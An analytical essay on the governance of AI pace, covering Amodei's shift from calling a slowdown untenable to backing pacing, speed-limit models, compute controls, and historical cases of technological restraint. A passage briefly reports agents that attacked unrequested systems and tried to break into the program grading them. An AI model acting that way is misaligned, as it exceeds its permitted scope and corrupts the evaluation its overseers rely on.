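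An AI system that does research is more like an overseer in a cotton mill than like the price of linen. The overseer really did give orders, and we can explain that without a theory of fetishism. But his authority came from the owner, and a worker who blamed only the overseer would have overlooked the owner's power to dismiss him. Similarly, "AI is speeding up AI research" is true, but it becomes a reification when the speaker forgets that companies chose to hand the research over. However, companies that delegate a task don't choose everything an agent does, and the agent may do the job in a way that nobody would have approved. People who set thousands of agents to work can't check each one as a mill owner could check one overseer.

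A self-sustaining acceleration would still be a conditional necessity, since somebody would have to keep supplying the chips and electricity. But it would need fewer people's consent. Lukács placed his hopes in workers partly because production stops when they do. AI researchers have some of that power today. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman by threatening to leave, and if enough researchers refused to work on frontier models, development would slow. Once AI agents can do the research, researchers will achieve much less by refusing, but the people who control the chips and electricity will still be able to stop it.

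## Whether frontier development can be slowed

The people who control the chips and electricity could halt frontier AI, but they compete with one another, so it is unclear whether they could agree even to slow it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that substantially slowing AI was untenable. In September he wrote that companies must slow down. His change of view deserves attention because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, and he gave his reasons both times.

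### The January argument

Amodei made his first argument near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and he relied on four premises:

1. The recipe is simple. Given enough data and computing power, powerful AI almost emerges by itself.
2. Companies are replaceable. If one held back, others would get there almost as soon.
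3. Rival states would carry on. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would not.
4. Nobody could enforce an agreement. AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that he could not see how to talk those countries into stopping.

The simple recipe is the only premise about technology, and the scaling laws support it, but it has little bearing on pace. Amodei thought AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or even from the control of fire. People learned to control fire several hundred thousand years ago, so an outcome can be inevitable in this sense and still leave people much choice about when it happens.

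The recipe matters mainly because rivals can follow it, which makes companies replaceable. Yet Amodei thought that laws and industry standards could handle the race among companies in democracies. His argument therefore depends on competition with rival states, and even there he thought some slowing was possible. If democracies denied authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years, they would gain a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He called it untenable to slow down by more than that lead.

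He also wrote that American policymakers had mostly rejected even modest measures because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which he called "the trap". Anthropic is one of the companies hoping to earn that money, and Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement.

### What had changed by September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei named two developments that had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of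 computers across the internet.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support because some such agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car.

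The recipe was as simple in September as it had been in January. Companies were also just as replaceable, which is presumably why Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators but not to slowing down alone. But his view of rival states had changed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he now described several agreements they might sign. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting both sides to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

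He also began to treat enforcement as a problem to work on, and called the evaluators the key to checking whether companies keep their promises. Before the essay appeared, more than 1,100 people had signed an open letter that circulated among the staff of frontier companies. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. The letter stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace", according to The AI Daily Brief. The signatories probably think such tools could be made.

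Nothing technical happened between January and September to make slowing easier. If anything, AI that helps to build AI makes it harder. Amodei changed his estimate of the danger and stopped treating other people's conduct as settled. His earlier claim that slowing was "untenable" was therefore largely a forecast of what politicians, rivals and competitors would do. Like Senator Blumenthal's forecast that there would be no pause, its accuracy depended partly on what the forecaster himself did. Amodei did state his assumptions about these people openly, which most speakers who call AI inevitable do not.

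He changed his mind about slowing development but not about stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. So by "infeasible" he means infeasible without verification. This is a claim of conditional necessity, and he states the condition. He thinks a pause is undesirable because he believes AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely.

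### What the extra time would be worth

The case for slowing depends on what people would do with the time. Amodei wrote in September that the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He likened studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks people can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

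In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the value of time mathematically. They assume that a technology is either beneficial or harmful, that nobody knows which at the start, and that scaling it up is irreversible. People can learn which it is by scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by waiting, because some effects take time to appear.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. At full scale it brings a gain of 10 a year if it is good and a loss of 10 a year if it is bad, and we are planning for two years. Scaling up fully right away is worth nothing on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is good, waiting is worth 5 on average, because half the time we gain 10 in the second year and otherwise we don't scale up.

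If we learn nothing by waiting, and can learn only by running the technology at half scale or more, half scale is best. In the first year we break even on average. In the second, we go to full scale and gain 10 if the technology is good, but are stuck with a loss of 5 if it is bad, for an average gain of 2.5. Even if waiting would show us whether the technology is good, we should scale up at once when the chance that it is good exceeds two-thirds.

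Koh and Sanguanmoo then consider how to regulate a company that may know more than the regulator and that gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this rule gives the best result that can be guaranteed whatever the company has learned and however its interests are skewed. Society has no reason to object if the company goes slower than the limit, because such a company is keener on risk than society and would hold back only for a good reason. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

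Koh and Sanguanmoo agree with Amodei that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, since further scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. In June 2026, they thought the time for any policy action might still be some way off. Their model has only one company and one regulator, so it leaves out Amodei's main worry, a foreign rival who scales up while the regulator waits.

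### How far a lead would stretch

We can roughly calculate how long a lead would last under Amodei's idea of spending it. Suppose the democracies are 12 months ahead, meaning that a rival working at full speed would need 12 months to get where they are now. If the democracies drop to half speed and the rival does not, they make six months' progress in a year while the rival makes twelve. Their lead shrinks to six months after one year and disappears after two. In general, the time a lead lasts is the lead divided by the difference between the two speeds.

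| Speed of the democracies | Speed of the rival | How long a 12-month lead lasts | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | Full | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 48 months | 12 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 48 months | 24 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely | 6 months for every year that passes |

The last column shows how much extra time for safety work the democracies gain compared with going at full speed. After 24 months at half speed, they have made 12 months' progress, so they have gained 12 months. If a rival continues at full speed, the extra time always equals the democracies' lead, and the speed they choose only changes how long a period it is spread over.

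Amodei's hope of an extra year or two looks optimistic. Epoch AI's comparison of hacking skills put the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Anthropic has also written that Chinese companies are not far behind on model intelligence. Using up a six-month lead would gain only six months, and Amodei wants to keep enough of the lead to beat the authoritarian countries comfortably.

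If the leading AI company slowed down, a rival who copies it would slow down too. Anthropic attributes Chinese companies' small lag to loopholes in export controls and to distillation of American models. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason for America to start slowing even before it has an international agreement, and adds that there would also be less to steal. Suppose half of a rival's progress comes from copying and slows in proportion to the leader's. When the leader drops to half speed, the rival drops to three-quarters. A six-month lead then lasts 24 months, in which the leader makes 12 months of progress, so the slowdown gains 12 months. Stricter chip controls would also make the lead last longer by slowing the rival directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the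 Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to tighten them.

*America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since it is the only country that can build a frontier model. The paper is right that people often give two incompatible warnings, that China is about to overtake the United States and that China depends on copying. If China's progress comes mostly from copying, it can catch up but will find it hard to overtake.

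The calculation still leaves out two things that could shorten a lead. A follower may have a backlog of published methods it has not yet used, which would let it move faster than the leader for a while. The calculation also assumes steady speeds. If AI research began to accelerate by itself, whoever reached that point first could gain more in a month than the other side gained in a year, and a country that had let its lead shrink to a few weeks might regret it.

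It is also unclear how much a lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei does not explain which capabilities matter, how large a lead in them a country needs, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and engineers also count. A country that knew it could be six months behind without much danger would have more time to slow down than one that feared being a week behind.

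### Who agreed and who objected

The public argument began a few days before Amodei's essay. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

OpenAI had also published its position before Amodei did. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the company asked for mandatory national safety requirements and for international work on when development "should slow or stop". Sam Altman endorsed pacing after Amodei's essay appeared, saying that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company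 SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, agreed that AI needed to slow down.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, although the chief scientist of his AI division had signed the open letter. The most powerful opponent was President Trump, who in the same week told his followers that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wanted to ban superintelligence. White noted in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world remained divided over how to balance safety and innovation.

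Within two weeks, three of the people best placed to speed up AI had said publicly that it should slow down. Their statements disprove the claim that nobody in the race can imagine slowing, but they don't commit anyone to doing it. ABC News points out that the leading companies could in theory slow their own models at any time, and that all of their proposals depend on others doing the same.

### What happened by December

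On 29 September, two weeks after he dismissed calls for restrictions, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote that it recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures would let outsiders see more of what the companies do, but would not limit the speed of development.

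The talks between America and China followed a similar course. During Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI always under human control. The two governments have gone further than Amodei thought likely in January, but they are still a long way from a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

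The companies got as far as discussing what such a limit would measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which restates the error that scaling laws describe. A model with an error of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7, meaning it is about as unsure as someone guessing among seven equally likely words.

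Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the figures for its models and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers). The last worry makes sense, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult work without making it better at predicting text, so a company held to a perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way.

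None of this had visibly slowed frontier development by early December. Amodei himself wrote in November that "everything is happening faster". Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks that month, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The clearest delay was financial. ABC News reports that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

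Altman's definition of pacing also makes it hard to check. If pacing means going slower than a company otherwise could, an outsider has to know how fast the company could have gone. Safety tests and monitoring take time and computing power, so they may have slowed development a little, but a company that did nothing to slow down could make the same claim. This is a good argument for fixed limits, and for evaluators who can see what a company is training before it releases anything.

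### Whose terms

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and adds that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He objects to who would be in charge. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race by September and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

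Karpf is especially sceptical about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who sit among Anthropic's employees, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

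Anthropic announced its arrangements a month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms give the evaluators more independence than Karpf feared, though Anthropic set them and no law stops it from changing them. Anyone can check his prediction about jobs in a few years by counting how many evaluators have moved to the companies they evaluated.

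Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he set out principles for a law that would also include a speed limit on self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws. A chief executive who only wanted comfortable rules would probably not have asked for these. Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to set an example the company also draws others into the race.

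A more sympathetic reading is that shared danger and the American companies' lead over their Chinese rivals made pacing possible. In the example of two firms that share the harm if either races, a firm does better to hold back if it is confident that the other will. The attacks by OpenAI's agents made the danger easier to believe in, and the lead meant that misjudging China would not be immediately fatal. This reading explains the timing better than self-interest does, since Anthropic had an interest in favourable rules in January too. But Anthropic's commercial position had also improved by September, so the timing does not show which reading is right.

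The pattern of endorsements fits both readings in part. A limit on the pace of development that applies to every company tends to preserve their ranking, so the leader loses least and a company trying to catch up loses most. This could explain why Zuckerberg objected, but it does not explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since their companies were not in the lead, or why OpenAI put off its share sale when Anthropic did not. Both motives probably played a part. The potters who petitioned Parliament in 1863 had a commercial reason to want a law that bound their competitors, but that didn't make it a bad law.

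### How the choice could close

Slowing may also become harder the longer governments wait. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) describes a plan that governments could adopt if they decided that frontier AI was too dangerous. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes the limit less effective, and inspect one another. People could still use existing models. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make this plan infeasible.

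The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to watch far smaller clusters. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and a country that destroyed them all could not prove it to a rival.

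As methods improve, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability could also fall by much more than two-thirds each year. Peter Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold fall a year. At that rate, a limit on training compute that just catches a dangerous model today would have to be 216,000 times lower in three years to catch an equally capable one, which is why the plan includes limits on research.

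He also judges how easily governments could reverse each of the fifteen developments. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need far less compute, and the creation, release or independent spread of dangerous models. He considers four reversible: tampering with chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and the lack of any credible penalty. He thinks the other six, such as the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks, would be difficult but not impossible to reverse.

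Three of the four reversible developments are political, and none of the five nearly irreversible ones is. Governments could therefore still remove the obstacles that Amodei stressed in January, which are rivals who won't agree and agreements that nobody can enforce. But while these obstacles last, companies keep producing better methods and more powerful models, which nobody can take back. "We can't slow down" may describe only the politics of 2026 and still become a technical fact some years later because people believed it.

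Peter Barnett's argument also weakens Amodei's distinction between pacing and pausing. Governments would need largely the same equipment, records and inspectors to slow AI as to halt it. If America and China could verify that neither exceeded a speed limit, they could probably also verify that both had stopped. A pause would still be harder to agree on, because a country would give up more by stopping than by slowing. But it would not be much harder to enforce, and the tools people are building for pacing include most of what a pause would need.

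He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. We can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or know what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic may again compare this to an estate agent's warning that the flat will be gone by tonight. But his list is easier to check than a sales pitch, because it sets out which changes would do the damage and how far each could be undone. Researchers can estimate the number of smuggled chips and the fall in training costs.

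He recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip production in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals. He calls the present costs relatively small. Some chip buyers would disagree, since he would have new chips report their location and steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. That would make the power to train AI easier to control and leave more of it with the few companies that own the data centres.

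## Whether AI can be reshaped or refused in use

Slowing frontier AI development would not settle whether anyone can limit the uses of existing models or turn AI to different purposes. Governments and professions have often tried to hold back things that other people badly wanted, so there is plenty of history to draw on.

### Four attempts at restraint

From the 1770s, and more strictly from the 1780s, Britain banned the export of textile machines and plans for them, and other laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate. But thousands of mechanics knew how the machines worked, and foreign manufacturers would pay well for that knowledge because British yarn was so cheap. Customs officers could search crates, but they had no way to detect what a mechanic had memorised. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for New York posing as a farm labourer,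 and by the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Parliament let workers emigrate from 1824 and dropped the export ban in 1843, by which time Belgium, France and the United States were building their own machines. The ban may have delayed foreign manufacturers by some years, but it is hard to tell because Europe was at war for much of the period.

Supersonic passenger flight was tried and then abandoned. In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France together set out to build supersonic airliners, which could halve the time from London to New York. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971, and in 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land. No airline could break the ban in secret, because everyone under the flight path hears the boom. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in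 2003. The ban was only part of the reason, since Concorde could legally cross the Atlantic and still lost out there to bigger jets that burned much less fuel per passenger. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, a few months after an American start-up flew a small supersonic aircraft.

Editing the genes of human embryos looks much harder to stop, since many laboratories have the skill and a clinic could do it in secret. Yet after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Apart from a third child from his experiment, nobody has credibly reported any other gene-edited baby, or any cloned one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts the genetic manipulation of humans among the valuable technologies that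 countries barely pursue, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it and it might make them more competitive.

The economic pull to edit embryos was weaker than that suggests. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by testing embryos, and any competitive gain would take a generation. The case is more useful for understanding detection. Scientists who edit embryos usually want credit and have to tell colleagues to get it, so their profession could enforce a rule that inspectors would have struggled to enforce.

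States had a much stronger reason to want nuclear weapons, because they thought their survival depended on them. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. It also concludes that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

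In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. Today there are nine. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they gave up. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is easier because a bomb programme needs large plants, which inspectors can visit, and usually a test, which instruments can detect from other continents.

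Civilian nuclear power shows that countries can also refuse a technology that is legal and useful. Italy banned it, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. One reason it gives for regulators' caution is that people blame them if they approve something that goes wrong but hardly thank them if it goes well. Until about 1970, the cost of plants fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of total capacity. Regulation and public opposition then led companies to build fewer plants and learn less, so limits on use also slowed development.

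### Counting the failures

We can't work out how often restraint succeeds from a list of successes, because the list leaves out the failures. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much further analysis. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes only cases in which somebody held back, so Britain's machinery ban would not qualify. Some of the entries are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the cars' heavy batteries and short range seem enough to explain it.

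Maas replies that our memory is biased in the opposite direction. We remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they abandoned, such as Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. He is probably right, so nobody knows the true rate of success.

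Grace also argues, without relying on the rate, that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Her example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She also complains that people treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited, and so count a pause as nothing if it can't last forever. The complaint is fair, and the four cases support it, since even the nuclear powers' partial success was worth a great deal. Penicillin is a weaker guide to AI, because hardly anyone saw its value in 1928, whereas investors have already bet heavily on AI.

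It also matters who would have received the money. AI Impacts estimates that artificially cooling the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, and nobody has done it. But no company could charge the world for cooler weather, whereas AI companies bill their customers every month. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation.

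### How AI compares

| Technology | Economic or military pull | Who could do it | Would others notice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting textile machines | Strong | Thousands of mechanics | Rarely | Ban failed |
| Supersonic airliners | Weak, given fuel costs | Three national or joint programmes | Always | Almost none flew |
| Editing human embryos | Weak so far | Many laboratories | Sometimes | One known breach |
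| Nuclear weapons | Strong | Dozens of states | Usually | Spread slowly, to nine states |
| Training frontier AI | Very strong | A few companies | The building, but not its purpose | Not visibly slowed |
| Driverless taxis | Strong | A few companies | Always | Limited by place and road |
| AI that prescribes drugs | Strong | Companies with state approval | Through medical records | Allowed in stages |
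| AI help with essays or proofs | Strong for each user | Over a billion people | Rarely | Rules aim at the result |

Few can build frontier AI, as with nuclear weapons, but the knowledge spreads easily, as it did with textile machines. Maas notes that states and companies have found it easiest to give up a technology unilaterally when development was long, the payoff was uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. Frontier AI has several owners, who sell each model while building the next. Outsiders can find a data centre, but AI Impacts warns that they may struggle to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine. It adds that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraining AI as effectively as nuclear power would not be enough.

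The economic incentive to automate is also unusually strong. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that about $15,000 worth of chips could do as much computing as a human brain. If software matched the brain's efficiency, almost any employer would be tempted to automate. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, and they took seriously the possibility that regulation might prevent it, though this would generally require lasting worldwide coordination. Two years later, as founders of Mechanize, they wrote that the future of AI was already settled.

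The table shows a different pattern for particular uses. A driverless taxi has to drive on public roads, and a prescription is useless unless a pharmacy accepts it, so an authority can intervene at a point the company can't avoid, but there is no such point when a student uses a chatbot at home.

### Limits people set in 2026

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, from running its driverless cars on freeways. Several of the cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

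So one state's decision about its own roads had national effects. But Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, a long ban would mean more injuries. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people defending the status quo for its own sake. That criticism doesn't fit a ban on one kind of road after a specific failure, though it would begin to fit if California kept the ban after Waymo had fixed the problem.

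Utah chose to allow AI prescribing in stages. In October it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. This is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but they would loosen the limit as evidence of safety comes in, while Utah loosens it based on the number of patients. It is too early to say whether the state would tighten the rules again after a bad result.

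Local opposition to data centres has a mixed record, and sometimes changes a project without stopping it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a very large data centre, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer changed the cooling system to use much less water and continued the project under the county's authority, and in December the state's utility regulator approved its electricity supply. A company that can't build in one place can usually try another, so local refusals do more to set conditions on data centres than to limit how many are built.

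AI's demand for electricity is also weakening resistance to nuclear power. Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline* cites a JPMorgan report that data centres are improving the economic case for small nuclear reactors, and criticises activists who oppose AI, data centres and nuclear power together. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that officials are using an alleged arms race with China to discard safety thresholds set during the Cold War. Both may be right, since reactors could be worth building for the climate even if a race is a poor reason to inspect them less carefully.

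Mathematicians have had to deal with uses of AI that they mostly can't see. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, found that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) reports that the committee still let authors and reviewers use AI, but limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions still rose to 1,665, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences, though they might have risen further without the cap. The video is a cleverer rule, because it tests whether a human being understands the proof, which is what the committee cares about.

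Thousands of mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans, but this rule has held only among those who accept it. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. A profession can refuse to hire or promote people who break its rules, but it can't penalize these companies that way because they don't seek academic jobs.

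### Whether slow adoption gives people control

The best-known argument that people can govern how AI is used is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that AI determines its own future. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

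Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms decide to adopt the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them, which they call diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

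Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 systems for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. In risky work, people want to understand a system before they rely on it, sometimes with good reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish making a capability available from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day.

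On one view, AI's benefits and harms come mainly from how people use it, so governments should worry less about the speed of development and concentrate on the many points at which people decide how to use it. We could then have fast progress at the frontier and still keep control.

The strongest reply is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in 2025 by people who expect AI to change the world within a few years. It argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also argues that the three users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company doesn't need a medical regulator's approval to use its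 own latest model.

The evidence about doctors doesn't clearly support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things.

Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been closer to the truth than their critics about the economy as a whole. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90 per cent of companies use AI but only 6 per cent see results. The critics have been closer about AI companies, where researchers' use of coding agents has grown very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. A hospital could still refuse a product then, but regulators would have less time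 to study each one before a stronger one arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore good for medicine, transport and courts, where somebody has to approve the use of AI, and weak for AI companies' use of their own models.

Slow adoption also gives people time, but not the power to decide how AI is used. If a firm takes ten years to reorganise its offices around AI, its managers may spend those years making the decisions while its clerks wait to hear them.

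### Who pays for refusing

A common objection is that refusing a technology only hurts whoever refuses it. The best evidence for this comes from nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year by rejecting it. When a country closes reactors and burns coal instead, some of the smoke also reaches its neighbours.

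Whether the same holds for AI depends on what kind of advantage a use brings. Suppose a hundred students compete for ten university places, and a chatbot adds ten points to anyone's essay. A student who refuses it alone falls ten points behind and may lose a place. If everyone uses it, the ranking stays roughly the same, but the students get less practice in writing. If the university replaces the essay with a supervised exam, nobody loses a place by refusing the chatbot. The chatbot helps a student only by putting them ahead of others, so the students would lose almost nothing if they all refused it together.

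Now suppose that an AI reading scans finds ten cancers in every thousand patients that doctors would have missed. A hospital that refuses it harms those ten patients, and the harm remains even if every hospital refuses. Many arguments about AI in work and education would be clearer if people said which kind of advantage they meant. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many productivity gains in law and scientific research merely feed an arms race. The surge in submissions to STOC looks like an example.

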